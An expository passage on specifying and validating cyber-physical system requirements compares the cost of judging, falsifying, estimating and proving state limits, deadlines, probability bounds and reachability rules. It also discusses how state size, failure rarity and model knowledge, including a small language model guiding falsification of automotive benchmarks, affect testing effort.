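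Some reachability requirements go beyond a limit on states. For example, a rule may require that passengers in a lift can always get to the ground floor. This means that from every state the lift can reach, at least one continuation goes there, though not every run has to. Adding an emergency button could make this rule true by creating new runs, whereas new runs can never make a rule true if an existing run breaks it. To turn the lift rule into a limit on states, an analyst must first compute which states the ground floor can be reached from.

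### The cost of each check

The table below compares the types of specification on each validation task. In the estimation row, $P$ is the true failure probability. "Reachability" here means the usual requirement that no run enters an unsafe state.

| Job | State limit | Order or deadline | Probability bound | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one run | One comparison per sample | Some memory, and sometimes a wait for the deadline | Impossible, since one run cannot break the bound | The same as for a state limit |
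| Find a failing run | From one simulation to none found in 15,000 | The same range in the ARCH-COMP results | One failure is not enough to refute the bound | The same search as for a state limit |
| Estimate how often runs fail | About $100/P$ plain runs for a 10% error | The same number, though each run may be longer | The same number, and the result decides compliance | The same number as for a state limit |
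| Prove compliance | An invariant or a reachable set, with a cost that grows with the state | The same after adding clocks or an automaton, which multiply the states | Exact calculation for a finite Markov chain, otherwise a simplified model | The same proof as for a state limit |
| Check that the rule expresses the intention | Review of the threshold, units and time window | Review of nesting and of words such as "until" | Review of the failure definition and the disturbance model | Review of the unsafe set and the allowed disturbances |

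Difficulty varies more between validation tasks than between requirement types, except for the probability bound. The type still matters in some cases. For instance, the worst-case computation needed to prove an LTL formula grows exponentially with the formula's length, and people often misread temporal operators. But three other factors explain much of the difference between cases.

**The number of state variables** mainly affects how hard proof is. In grid-based methods such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells. Plain sampling avoids this growth because the number of runs needed depends on the failure probability, not the number of variables. Each run may still take longer, and guided search can become harder when there are many inputs to choose.

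**The rarity of failure** mainly affects testing. AT53 and AT1 are requirements for the same car, but a random drive is thousands of times more likely to violate AT53 than AT1. A proof must rule out rare failures as well as common ones, since a single possible failure makes the claim false. A system that stays only just within its limits can also be hard to prove safe, because a small over-approximation can cause a false alarm.

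Knowledge of the model can reduce the work in every job. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured its effect on AT1 with a smaller language model, GPT-5 nano, in two tests with the same car and speed limit. When the inputs were identified only by numbers and the rule was withheld, GPT-5 nano needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run of ten. When it was given the rule and told which inputs were the throttle and the brake, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed.

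Engineers can also supply such knowledge by hand. To test a speed limit, they might direct the search towards drives with more throttle and less brake. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) combined such hints with the robustness of the formula. On the 2021 competition benchmarks, the two versions of its tool produced 7.9% and 11.9% more tests that revealed a failure than a search guided by robustness alone. However, a wrong hint can lead the search to keep testing inputs that cause no failures.

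The type of requirement often affects difficulty by changing these factors. A deadline adds a clock to the state, and a longer time window gives the system more chances to fail. A tester who knows the size of the state, the likely failure rate and how the system works can therefore predict the effort better than one who knows only the type of requirement.
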